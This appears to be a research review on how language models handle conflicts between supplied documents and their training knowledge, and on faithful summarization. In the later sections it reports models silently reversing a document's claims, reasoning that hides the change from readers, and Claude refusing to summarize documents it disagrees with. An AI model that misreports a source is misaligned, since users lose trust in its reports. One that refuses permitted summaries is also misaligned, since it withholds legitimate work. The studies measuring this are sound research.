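Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also recommends simpler instructions. It advises users to state that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session, because Gemini may fall back on its training data when the prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by saying that crabs are fictional. It also suggests putting the most important restrictions at the end of the prompt, because the model may ignore them if they come too early.

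Anthropic similarly advises telling Claude to use only the supplied documents, not its general knowledge, and explicitly allowing it to say that it doesn't know. It also suggests having Claude find a supporting quotation for each claim after writing a draft, and delete any claim without one. This can remove unsupported claims, but the model looks for evidence for something it has already written, much like the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that adding citations afterwards increases the risk of a mismatch between answer and source.

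Neither guide reports how often its advice works. The instructions cost little to try, but users should test them on their own documents.

### The same model does both steps

A model that relies on its training data rather than the supplied document may also do so when it selects quotations, judges relevance or rewrites the input. It could quote a sentence that agrees with its training data and leave out one that doesn't. The user would see an accurate quotation and no sign that anything was missing.

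Banerjee and colleagues found evidence that models cite less accurately when the supplied text contradicts general knowledge. In those cases, the gap widened between how often models answered correctly and how often they also cited the right lines. Citations are therefore a less reliable check when users most need one.

Even the right quotation doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. A model could copy "The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917" and still answer "Germany". A quotation can also be exact but support only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked 14 models to back up clinical claims with quotations. One prompt asked for a short passage copied from the source, and another for a passage supporting every point in the claim. The second prompt raised the share of fully supported claims by 11.3 percentage points on average, while the share of exact quotations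 hardly changed. The second prompt's wording is worth borrowing because it improved support in every model tested, though it made the quotations about 27 percent longer.

Having a model check the quotations afterwards catches some of these errors, but it also creates false alarms. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked whether cited pages supported the claims in legal briefs. They often accepted a page merely because it was on the same topic. A stricter prompt required them to look for the quoted words and for support of the specific claim. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 caught 87.0 percent of the difficult errors, up from 51.5 percent, but its false-positive rate rose from 16.1 to 30.8 percent.

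## When current models obey, and how far the effect reaches

A document can change a model's answer without any instruction to use it, so any test of an instruction needs a comparison with the same document and no instruction. Otherwise the measured effect of the instruction includes the effect of the document.

### Text that changes answers unasked

Words in a prompt become more probable in the reply, even when they are irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. If a prompt states that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in, "France" becomes a more probable answer. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 open models and found the same effect for whole sentences, including false ones.

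One study tested how adding a sentence to the prompt affects answers to short factual questions. With only the question in the prompt, six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 74.1 percent correctly on average. An irrelevant true sentence lowered this to 55.9 percent, and a false sentence about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered it to 46.5 percent. The three instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow requests, were harder to disrupt than the three base models, which had not. The false sentence lowered the instruction-tuned models' average from 80.3 to 63.0 percent. These scores don't distinguish answers taken from the false sentence from other mistakes.

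The wording of a claim also affects whether a model follows it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) made false versions of 3,462 facts and worded each one in 19 ways. They then asked each model two yes-or-no questions. Given the claim that London is the capital of France, a model counted as following it only if it denied that Paris is the capital and agreed that London is. They dropped every fact that a model got wrong without the claim, so each remaining case was a knowledge conflict. Their score equals 1 minus the memorization ratio.

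Across 16 models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority ranked significantly above average, while claims with "might", rhetorical questions and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly below. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high, but a model can answer according to a supposition without treating it as true.

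The low rank of belief reports, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", fits Jhang's finding that models discount hearsay. The low rank is also further evidence that the opinion-based prompt works through its question rather than its quotation, although the belief report is a single sentence and the prompt attributes a whole passage to Bob.

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the false claims less than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed them less than base models did, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 percentage points more than its base version. But results from one-line claims may not carry over to real documents. Augenstein reports that references to outside sources had little to do with how much a model used text from real searches, whereas Du and colleagues found that appeals to authority worked well.

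### Why early studies disagreed

Two influential studies seem to contradict each other on whether models follow documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped the answer in a passage and found that a model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and a model trained on news questions up to 75 percent of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that models usually followed the documents, even when every supplied passage supported a false answer. In that test, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7 percent and GPT-4 one of 8.9 percent.

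The passages seem to be the main reason. The second study tested this by giving the same models two kinds of false passage with the same instruction. For the first kind, the researchers asked a model for its answer and some supporting background, then swapped the name in that background. One result was "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Given this passage, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Nearly everything in the sentence except "London" still points to Washington, so the passage is evidence against the answer it was meant to support.

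For the second kind, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting the false answer. One passage calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and adds that the government's website lists it as the capital and that the royal palace is there. Models mostly followed passages like this. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio across eight models ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent on questions about people, places and works, and from 2.6 to 44.9 percent on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model resisted a fluent passage, and traced 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a question that hinted at the true answer, or a common-sense fact that a passage can't easily override.

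Fluency may not be the only reason models follow the new passages. The passages also repeat the false answer and include invented evidence for it, and either could make a model more likely to follow them.

The models differed as well. Longpre and colleagues used T5, an older kind of model, and trained it on the question collection that supplied most of their tests. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, and only 1.5 percent on questions whose answers had not. Much of the model's failure to follow the passage therefore involved answers it had learned in that training. T5 had also trained on search results that sometimes lacked the answer, which rewards ignoring the passage. Training it on passages that always contained the answer made it much less likely to give a memorized answer instead of the one in the passage.

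*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) sums up the disagreement as 47 percent stubborn against 96 percent compliant. The 96 percent fits ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7. Longpre and colleagues do not report the 47 percent. Their nearest figure is 47.5 percent, the share of invented names among the 40 answers they read that matched neither source.

### Five newer models and a one-sentence document

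Jeripity Venkata's own experiments are more useful than that summary because they cover newer models. They pair each of 450 questions from PopQA, a collection built from Wikidata, with a one-sentence false document. Random selection made some of the documents absurd, such as one in which an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE is the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

The table shows how often five models gave the document's answer under four conditions, and how often they answered correctly with no document. The last two columns come from a separate test with 100 of these questions.

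| Model | Correct with no document | Document, no instruction | Document after the model's own answer | "Based ONLY on the following document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
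| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

When instructed to use only the document, the models followed it 100 percent of the time. Four of the five already followed it at least 96 percent of the time without the instruction, so only Llama had much room to improve. The 100 percent figure probably excludes answers that matched neither of the two sources, because a breakdown of the same test includes rates as low as 91 percent.

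The opposite instruction provides better evidence that these models obey when told which source to prioritize. Shown the same false sentence with a warning that it might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6.1 percent of the time, down from nearly always. Llama and DeepSeek obeyed much less well. Missing knowledge can't fully explain this, since Gemini knew slightly fewer answers than Llama and still followed the document far less when told not to.

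The default rates might be lower in a stricter test, for two reasons. The models did not know many of the answers, so they often had no remembered answer that conflicted with the document. Jeripity Venkata kept these questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues removed them, as did Du and colleagues. The scoring may also have been too lenient because, like Zhou and colleagues' scoring, it relied on matching words.

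### After the model has already answered

In the third condition in the table, the model first answered the question from memory. In the next message, it was told that a new source disagreed, given the false sentence and asked the question again. GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the document about 14 percentage points less often than when they saw it at the start, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. DeepSeek's rate fell the most, but about a quarter of its replies matched neither its first answer nor the document's, so much of the drop was not a return to its first answer.

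Mentioning an earlier answer had less effect on the commercial models. When a single message gave "You said" and the model's answer, followed by the document, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 still followed the document 94 to 98 percent of the time. Having given the answer in an earlier turn seems to affect them more than being told about it, but only the two-turn version said that a source disagreed, which could itself have made the models more cautious.

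It is sensible for users to supply the document before asking anything, or to start a new conversation if the model has already answered from memory. Jeripity Venkata did not test whether the "ONLY" instruction would also overcome an earlier answer.

A search system can create a similar conflict by returning one passage that agrees with the model's memory and another that contradicts it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9 percent with two false passages and 65.4 percent with one false passage and one that supported its memory. Even with two false passages and one supporting passage, the ratio was 50.3 percent. Newer models may weigh such passages differently, but results from a single document are clearly a poor guide to prompts with several.

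### Famous facts and changing facts

Models are less likely to follow a document that contradicts a well-known fact. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the two-turn conversation, Claude followed the document on 95.3 percent of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of those about the most famous. The rate fell from 94.6 to 71.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6 to 53.8 percent for Llama. Gemini's rate again barely changed. When the models saw the document first, only Llama showed a large gap, from 94.7 to 72.0 percent.

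Part of this gap may reflect what each model knew. When given the single message that mentioned its earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83.0 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had got right. The other models showed no reliable difference, though the commercial ones resisted the document so rarely in that version that a difference would have been hard to detect.

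Augenstein describes a test in which models more readily gave up facts that never change than facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. Whether a fact changes was a better predictor of the outcome than its popularity. This is unfortunate because people often supply a document when a fact has changed.

Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result, because most of the questions were about the directors, authors and genres of existing works, which don't change however often people edit the entry.

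### When the document is not supposed to win

Following a document is a mistake when the task calls for the model's own knowledge. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tests the same facts in tasks that call for different sources. One task was to copy the sentence that answers a question, another was to answer only from the passage, and a third was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. The passage either agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

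Conflict made little difference to copying, but it hurt performance on the other two tasks. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to answer strictly from the passage and use no outside knowledge, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it knew. When it had to answer from memory, a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 percent, while an absurd one cut it only to 71.8 percent.

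These results are much worse than those of GPT-5.5 in the 100-question test, although the instructions were similar. The models are different versions, but the differences in the questions and passages probably matter more. Sun and colleagues tested only answers that a model gave consistently and defended against the alternative, so every contradicted answer was one the model held with some firmness. Many of their questions also have real sources supporting both answers. One asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, where one passage says fishing and another says fields like IT, medicine and education. When a model has to answer such a question from memory, a plausible passage can sway it more easily than a false sentence about who directed a film. The questions also had four answer options, so a wrong choice did not always mean that the model had used the wrong source.

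Stricter wording did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues tested the instructions "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo 2. Compared with the weakest wording, the strictest raised Mistral's average score across all tasks from 45.7 to 49.5 percent but lowered OLMo 2's from 45.2 to 30.8. When Mistral had to answer from a plausible contradicting passage, it scored lowest with the strictest wording.

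Repeating the passage helped more. When the researchers pasted it in several times, models' ability to answer from it improved at least as much as when the prompt explained why the passage's claim was right. Repetition also interfered less when the task called for the model's memory. Anyone can paste a short document in twice, but with several documents this may favour whichever answer appears most often.

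Conflict also affects the models that researchers use as judges. A judge should compare a reply with the reference answer, regardless of what it has learned about the subject. In one example, a passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. A model's reply repeated the passage, and the reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, compared with 0.90 among people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A faithfulness score from an unchecked judge can therefore be too low when the document is false.

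### Ten ways of giving the instruction

The wording of an instruction matters most where a model resists the document. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, tested only such cases. They gave three models false passages with no instruction and kept questions on which the model still did not give the passage's answer. They then added each of ten instructions after the passage. These ranged from "Answer the question based on the context" to "Ignore what you know. The context is the only source of truth", and some presented the passage as fiction or a hypothetical case. (The study's main subject is machine-optimized text added to the passage, which in most of its tests moved more answers than the best instruction.)

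They took two kinds of passage from existing collections. One kind was written to assert a false fact throughout, such as that the BBC develops macOS. The other is real web text in which the collection's makers replaced only the first mention of the answer. The table shows the share of answers that followed the passage.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written passages, no instruction, before selection | 46% | 54% | 42% |
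| Resisted written passages, worst instruction | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| Resisted written passages, best instruction | 96% | 69% | 99% |
| Resisted web text, worst instruction | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Resisted web text, best instruction | 74% | 39% | 54% |

The best instruction for one model was not always good for another. "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth of the ten instructions on Llama and last on Gemma. Dinh Ho and colleagues picked the best instruction after seeing the results, so a user who chose one in advance should expect somewhat weaker results.

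In one example, the wording of the instruction changed the answer. Given a passage that places Paris in Asia and no instruction, Mistral answered that Paris is in Europe. Adding "Only use the context to answer" made no difference, but Mistral switched to Asia when told to follow the context strictly even if it was false, and also when told to ignore its prior knowledge. Both of the successful instructions make explicit which source takes priority, but one passage can't show that they work better in general.

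Every instruction in the table also asked for a one-word answer. On Gemma, the same instruction moved 80.6 percent of answers to match the passage without that request and 99.4 percent with it. When not limited to one word, Gemma sometimes gave the passage's answer and then added that it was incorrect in reality, which did not count as following.

### Reconciling 100 percent with 40 percent

Much of the gap between this study's results and the 100 percent in Jeripity Venkata's test arises because this study kept only resisted questions, where the passage alone had not changed the model's answer. Adding the other questions back gives a rough estimate for all the written passages. It assumes that the questions tested were typical of the resisted ones, and that the instruction did not undo any answer that already followed the passage. With the best instruction, Llama would follow the passage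 about 98 percent of the time, Mistral about 86 percent and Gemma nearly 100 percent. With the worst, the figures would be between 72 and 80 percent. So even these small models usually follow a false passage when told to, but the wording of the instruction can change a quarter of their answers.

The models are also far smaller than those in the 100-question test. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Du and colleagues found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less. Better instruction-following is a more likely explanation. It would make a model follow or ignore a document as instructed, and the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's test did both.

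The poor results on web text are due to the type of passage. Only the first mention of the answer was changed, so the rest of the passage often contradicts the new answer, as in the sentence about London and the Washington Monument. Another altered passage begins by describing Lady Macbeth as the Thane of Lochaber, then tells how Macbeth has Banquo murdered. Llama's answer, "Banquo", may have come from the passage rather than from what the model had learned about the play in training. The best instruction moved 28 to 61 percent of answers when the true answer still appeared in the text, and 48 to 85 percent when it did not. Legitimate documents seldom contradict themselves in this way, so the lower figures reflect damaged text more than ordinary use.

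Scoring may explain some of the remaining difference. Dinh Ho and colleagues had a model read every answer in full, and its labels closely matched a person's on part of the data. They also tried simply searching for the passage's answer in replies to resisted passages shown without an instruction. None of these replies followed the passage, but the search counted 71 to 98 percent of them as doing so because the models named the false answer to deny it. Jeripity Venkata used similar word matching. Its effect on those results is unknown, but someone needs to read the replies to check high rates of following without an instruction.

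### Repeating an answer and taking up the fact

A model can correctly repeat a fact from a document when asked about it directly, but fail to use that fact in its other answers. For example, if a memo says that a company's head office has moved from London to Lisbon, a model might answer "Lisbon" when asked where the office is, but still recommend a London airport for a visit.

Dinh Ho and colleagues tested for this with follow-up questions. After giving the model the passage saying that the BBC develops macOS, they asked which country the developer of macOS is based in, when it was founded and what time zone it is in. The passage did not contain the answers, but the model could give them when asked about the BBC directly. To answer the follow-up questions, it had to combine the passage's claim with facts about the BBC from its training.

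The best of the ten instructions produced the right follow-up answer 55 percent of the time on Llama, 46 percent on Mistral and 44 percent on Gemma. In the macOS case, Gemma's follow-up answers still described Apple, a company founded in 1976, based in the United States and on Pacific time. The best instruction had changed 99 percent of Gemma's direct answers, so success on the direct question is a poor guide to success on the follow-up. Bi and colleagues had already found a similar but smaller gap on an older model, using questions with several steps.

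These figures need careful reading, because a model told to use only the passage arguably should abstain rather than add what it knows about the BBC. An answer about Apple would still be wrong, since neither the passage nor the instruction supports it. The test was also small, with 20 passages per model, all about places or the locations of organizations.

In tasks that go beyond looking something up, a user who checks only whether the model can report a changed fact may miss that its later calculations or advice still depend on the old one. It is safer to ask a question whose answer would differ if the model had used the new fact. It is also safer to have the model state the new fact first and then reason from it in writing, though Dinh Ho and colleagues did not test this.

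### Asking the same question again

Dinh Ho and colleagues also checked whether the effect of an instruction lasts. They included the passage and the instruction only in the first message, and the next two messages only repeated the question. The table covers questions on which the model had followed the passage at first.

| Still following the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
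| Second time asked | 81% | 78% | 52% |
| Third time asked | 97% | 73% | 68% |

Gemma abandoned the passage's answer almost half the time, although nothing in the conversation had challenged it. When asked a third time, Llama and Gemma returned to the passage's answer in some cases. They may treat a repeated question as a sign that their last answer was wrong, and so switch each time it is asked. That would explain the results for Llama and Gemma but not for Mistral, which kept shifting towards answers from its memory.

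Though people rarely ask an identical question three times, they do ask for confirmation and return to earlier points. By then, models of this size, at least, may no longer follow an instruction given in the first message. Repeating the instruction with each important question takes little effort, but whether this would prevent these reversals is untested.

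## Reporting a source the model disagrees with

When a model answers a question with the true answer instead of the false one in a supplied passage, it may have misinterpreted the request. That explanation is less plausible when the user asks for a summary, which should report what the document claims, true or not. For example, a doctor who uses a model to extract a patient's symptoms from a note needs them as the patient described them, even if they make little medical sense.

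Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how faithfully 22 models report documents. Some were the same model saved at different stages of training. All 22 reported a document less faithfully when they disagreed with it. An instruction to be faithful helped most of the models that received it but made a few worse.

### Matched documents

The test uses 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document makes a claim that models accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs. The other makes a claim that conflicts with what models have learned, such as that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. The basic prompt asks for a one-sentence summary.

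The faithfulness gap compares the two versions:

Faithfulness gap = % reported faithfully when the model agrees − % reported faithfully when it disagrees

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, faithfully reported 99.0 percent of the documents it agreed with and 66.7 percent of the others, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model's own view made no difference. But a model that misreported every document would also have a gap of zero, so the two rates matter as well.

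In 386 of the pairs, the version that models reject is harmful because it spreads misinformation about health or science, or a stereotype about a group of people. Another 248 pairs concern plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 concern contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a proper scientific hypothesis. These pairs serve as a control because models should not firmly favor either version.

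### What counts as unfaithful

Suppose a document reports that a large study confirmed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. (They can actually remember things for months.) These invented summaries show how the test would score different replies:

| Kind of reply | Invented summary | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A large study confirmed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. | Yes |
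| Report with a separate note | A large study confirmed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. [Note: this contradicts other research.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. | No |
| Loaded wording | A study falsely concluded that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. | No |
| Inserted correction | A study confirmed that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. However, they remember things for months. | No |
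| Reframing | This appears to be a parody of a scientific report. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document because it contains false information. | No |
| Silent reversal | A large study found no evidence that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. | No |

Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, labelled the summaries. On a sample of 100, it always agreed with the majority of five human raters about whether a summary was faithful. The sample was small and came from only one model's replies, but a bigger problem is how the categories are defined. The judge's instructions treat "according to the document" as hedging, although many people would consider it a normal way to begin a summary. They also list "claims" as a sign of hedging, yet use the word in their example of an acceptable report with a note. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) tries to avoid forcing a yes-or-no label on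 such cases by adding one category for summaries that a reader can check only with outside knowledge and another for those open to different interpretations.

The rule against inserted corrections is easier to defend, because when an objection starts with "However", the reader can't tell whether it comes from the document or the model. Putting the objection in a bracketed note makes its origin clearer.

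### Refusing openly and reversing silently

Each of the 22 models faithfully reported at least 94 percent of the documents it agreed with, so they could all do the task. Their gaps ranged from 3.8 points to 32.3 points, the largest being Claude's. The average gap was 30.7 points for harmful claims, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and close to zero for contested questions.

Models with wide gaps failed in very different ways, as their summaries of the harmful documents show:

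| | Faithful | Refusal | Silent reversal | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 23.9% |
| Tulu-3 70B | 36.3% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 16.8% |

Tulu-3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and these figures are for a version saved partway through its training. Its overall gap, 31.2 points, is almost the same as Claude's. But Claude mostly refused, which at least lets users know they need to read the document themselves, whereas Tulu gave users the opposite of the document's actual position for nearly half of the harmful documents.

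Across all topics, refusals and inserted corrections made up roughly three quarters of Claude's failures. If refusals counted as acceptable, its gap would shrink to about 13 points.

Claude's refusals were also concentrated on stereotypes. It faithfully reported 87.5 percent of the documents containing misinformation about health and science, but only 25.2 percent of those containing stereotypes. The true and false versions of the stereotype documents are less closely matched, because they differ in more than truth. One document says that people of all religions vary widely in their behaviour, while its false counterpart calls the members of one religion criminal, so Claude may have been reacting more to the insult than to the falsehood.

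Models can also fail to follow the evidence in a text when a question touches on a stereotype. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,032 pairs of questions, each with one question that touches on a stereotype and one contrasting question. In 4.7 to 18.9 percent of cases, the models got the stereotype question wrong and the contrasting one right, although the text supported the correct answer. No human participant did this. Comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggest that the problem emerges during that training.

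### Larger models and preference training

In all five open model families, the gap was wider in the larger of the two finished models. For Llama 3.1, it was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, and suggest that larger models have stronger prior beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably.

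Size can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than any of those models and had a gap of only 15.8 points. The effect of size also depends on how a model has been trained, as the gaps at three stages of training show:

| | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
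| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. It at least doubled the gap in all four cases. Before this training, the larger Tulu model was slightly more faithful than the smaller one.

This training also made the failures harder to see. For Tulu-3 70B, silent reversals of harmful documents rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. The training greatly amplified a tendency the model already had, since reversal was more common than hedging from the start. Zahraei and colleagues say that the training removed the hedges that would have revealed the model's disagreement, but hedging also rose slightly, from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

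The preference pairs may have taught models that repeating a harmful claim is worse than misreporting a document. Zahraei and colleagues tested the role of safety training by training their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without the safety-related examples. Removing these examples reduced the gap on harmful documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points, while the gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0. Safety examples therefore contribute to the gap on harmful documents, but most of it remained without them.

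In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models correct their sources more often. They replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones and asked models to summarize the altered texts. If a text calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, for example, a model might write that he was Chinese. GPT-4o restored the original detail and left out the false one in just over 5 percent of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often.

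These rates look low next to Tulu's, but they are percentages of all altered details, including those the summaries left out, so the rate among details that a summary did mention must be higher. The rate also depended strongly on where a detail appeared. GPT-4o silently corrected 11.8 percent of the details in the first quarter of a text and 1.0 percent in the last, perhaps because Wikipedia articles put their most important facts first. In a summary of such a text, the first details to check are therefore the names and dates from the text's opening paragraphs.

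### Reasoning before the summary

When Zahraei and colleagues told each model to think step by step about what the document claimed before writing the summary, the gap widened in 17 of the 22 models. In Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It narrowed in four versions of Tulu-3, all of which had already had preference training.

When Claude reasoned first, it faithfully reported only 10.3 percent of the documents it disagreed with and 42.4 percent of those it agreed with. Both rates fell sharply and by almost the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed, from 32.3 to 32.1 points. Claude often described a document as satire, a hypothetical case or a fabrication instead of reporting its claim.

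*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* points out that people increasingly read a model's reasoning to find out why it followed or rejected a document. In this test, the reasoning was informative for some models but not for others. In 65.1 percent of cases where Claude disagreed with the document, it argued in its reasoning that the document was untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting what it said. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style without mentioning that it was about to change the claim, so someone checking its reasoning would have found no sign of trouble.

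Claude was also right to be suspicious, because the documents were fabricated. They described large studies confidently but gave no data, and step-by-step reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice this. The result may therefore apply less to genuine reports, which name their researchers and include their figures.

### Real posts

Zahraei and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the ordinary prompt, the models misreported 40.9 percent of the posts on average. When the models reasoned first, the average fell to 30.5 percent, and every model improved. Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, improved most, from 43.0 to 16.8 percent. Whether reasoning helps or harms therefore depends on the document, so a general rule against it isn't justified.

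Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in only two of the 4,592 summaries. Most failures were hedges. The claims in the posts were less forceful than those in the invented studies, and Zahraei and colleagues think this led models to soften the posts' claims instead of reversing them.

The failure rates could just as well be too high, though the paper treats them as a lower bound on the problem. The posts averaged 38 words, and "the author claims that" is a reasonable way to report what a stranger wrote on Reddit. Models might hedge just as much when summarizing a true post. The test included no matching true posts for comparison, so it can't measure how much of the hedging came from disagreement.

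### Telling the model to be faithful

For the prompt remedy, Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to "report ONLY what the document states", without the model's own "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", and to be strictly faithful to the source. They tried it on 15 models. The table shows how often seven of them faithfully reported documents they disagreed with:

| | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction | Change in points |
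|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.0% | 93.5% | +8.5 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

Across all 15 models, the median change was a gain of 8.8 points, and three models gained more than 15 points. Zahraei and colleagues count five models as worse off, but one of these had no overall change, and another lost only 0.3 points.

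They conclude that prompting is not a solution. Their example is a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" this. Such failures are serious, but the instruction made them rare. In runs without a system prompt (a general message about the model's role), it cut GPT-4o's silent reversals from 8.7 to 0.6 percent. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the instruction closed most of the gap.

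Li and colleagues similarly found that a two-sentence instruction to use only the given text roughly halved silent corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The instruction's effect on Claude depended on the topic. It raised faithfulness on mathematics from 64.3 to 91.3 percent, but on stereotypes only from 25.2 to 39.7 percent. It seems to have been much better at stopping Claude from correcting sums than at getting it to repeat insults. Claude faithfully reported 73.1 percent of documents that get a plain fact wrong, such as one in which the Sun orbits the Earth, with or without the instruction. The same model had obeyed almost completely in Jeripity Venkata's test with one-sentence documents, so a good score on short trivia questions doesn't guarantee faithful summaries.

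The instruction made Gemma-3 12B less faithful when summarizing documents containing stereotypes. With the ordinary prompt, it faithfully reported 86.9 percent of them, often by stating the claim and disagreeing honestly in a separate note. The instruction banned opinions of any kind to stop the model from tampering with the summary, which also ruled out these notes. The notes disappeared, and faithfulness on this topic fell to 60.6 percent.

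The lost notes probably don't explain the whole drop in Gemma-3 12B's faithful summaries of stereotypes. Those summaries fell by about 74, but the model had added only about 60 notes across all topics. The larger Gemma-3 27B added notes even more often, yet it became more faithful when the instruction banned them. Without notes, a model can either report the claim plainly or misreport it, and the ban moved the 12B model toward misreporting and the 27B model toward plain reporting.

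The effect also varied by task. Zahraei and colleagues asked models what each study concluded, with a nearly identical ban on adding knowledge or judgment. The gap was only 1.3 points for Gemma-3 12B, but 24.0 for GPT-4o and 29.2 for Claude. A prompt that works for questions about a document may need separate testing for summaries.

They also asked models to extract the study's conclusion in the document's own language. The gap was narrower than for summaries in 18 of the 21 models with a result. It widened for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B (from 7.2 to 11.8 points) and an early version of OLMo-3 7B (from 5.0 to 6.7), and for Claude (from 32.3 to 45.4). Asking for exact wording is worth trying with most of these models, but it seems to have made the problem worse for Claude, perhaps because it ruled out paraphrase.

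Zahraei and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these other formats, but got empty or unusable replies. The results therefore provide little evidence about newer models.

### Retraining and steering

Preference training might narrow the gap if it used different pairs. Zahraei and colleagues took Tulu-3 8B as it was before preference training and trained it on 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the better answer was a faithful summary of a document that models disagree with, and the worse answer was an unfaithful one. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the version trained on the original pairs.

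That halves the gap, but the starting model's gap was only 6.3 points in the same test. Even preference training designed to reward faithful summaries left the model slightly less faithful than it was before any preference training. Zahraei and colleagues also didn't measure whether the new model was less capable or less safe.

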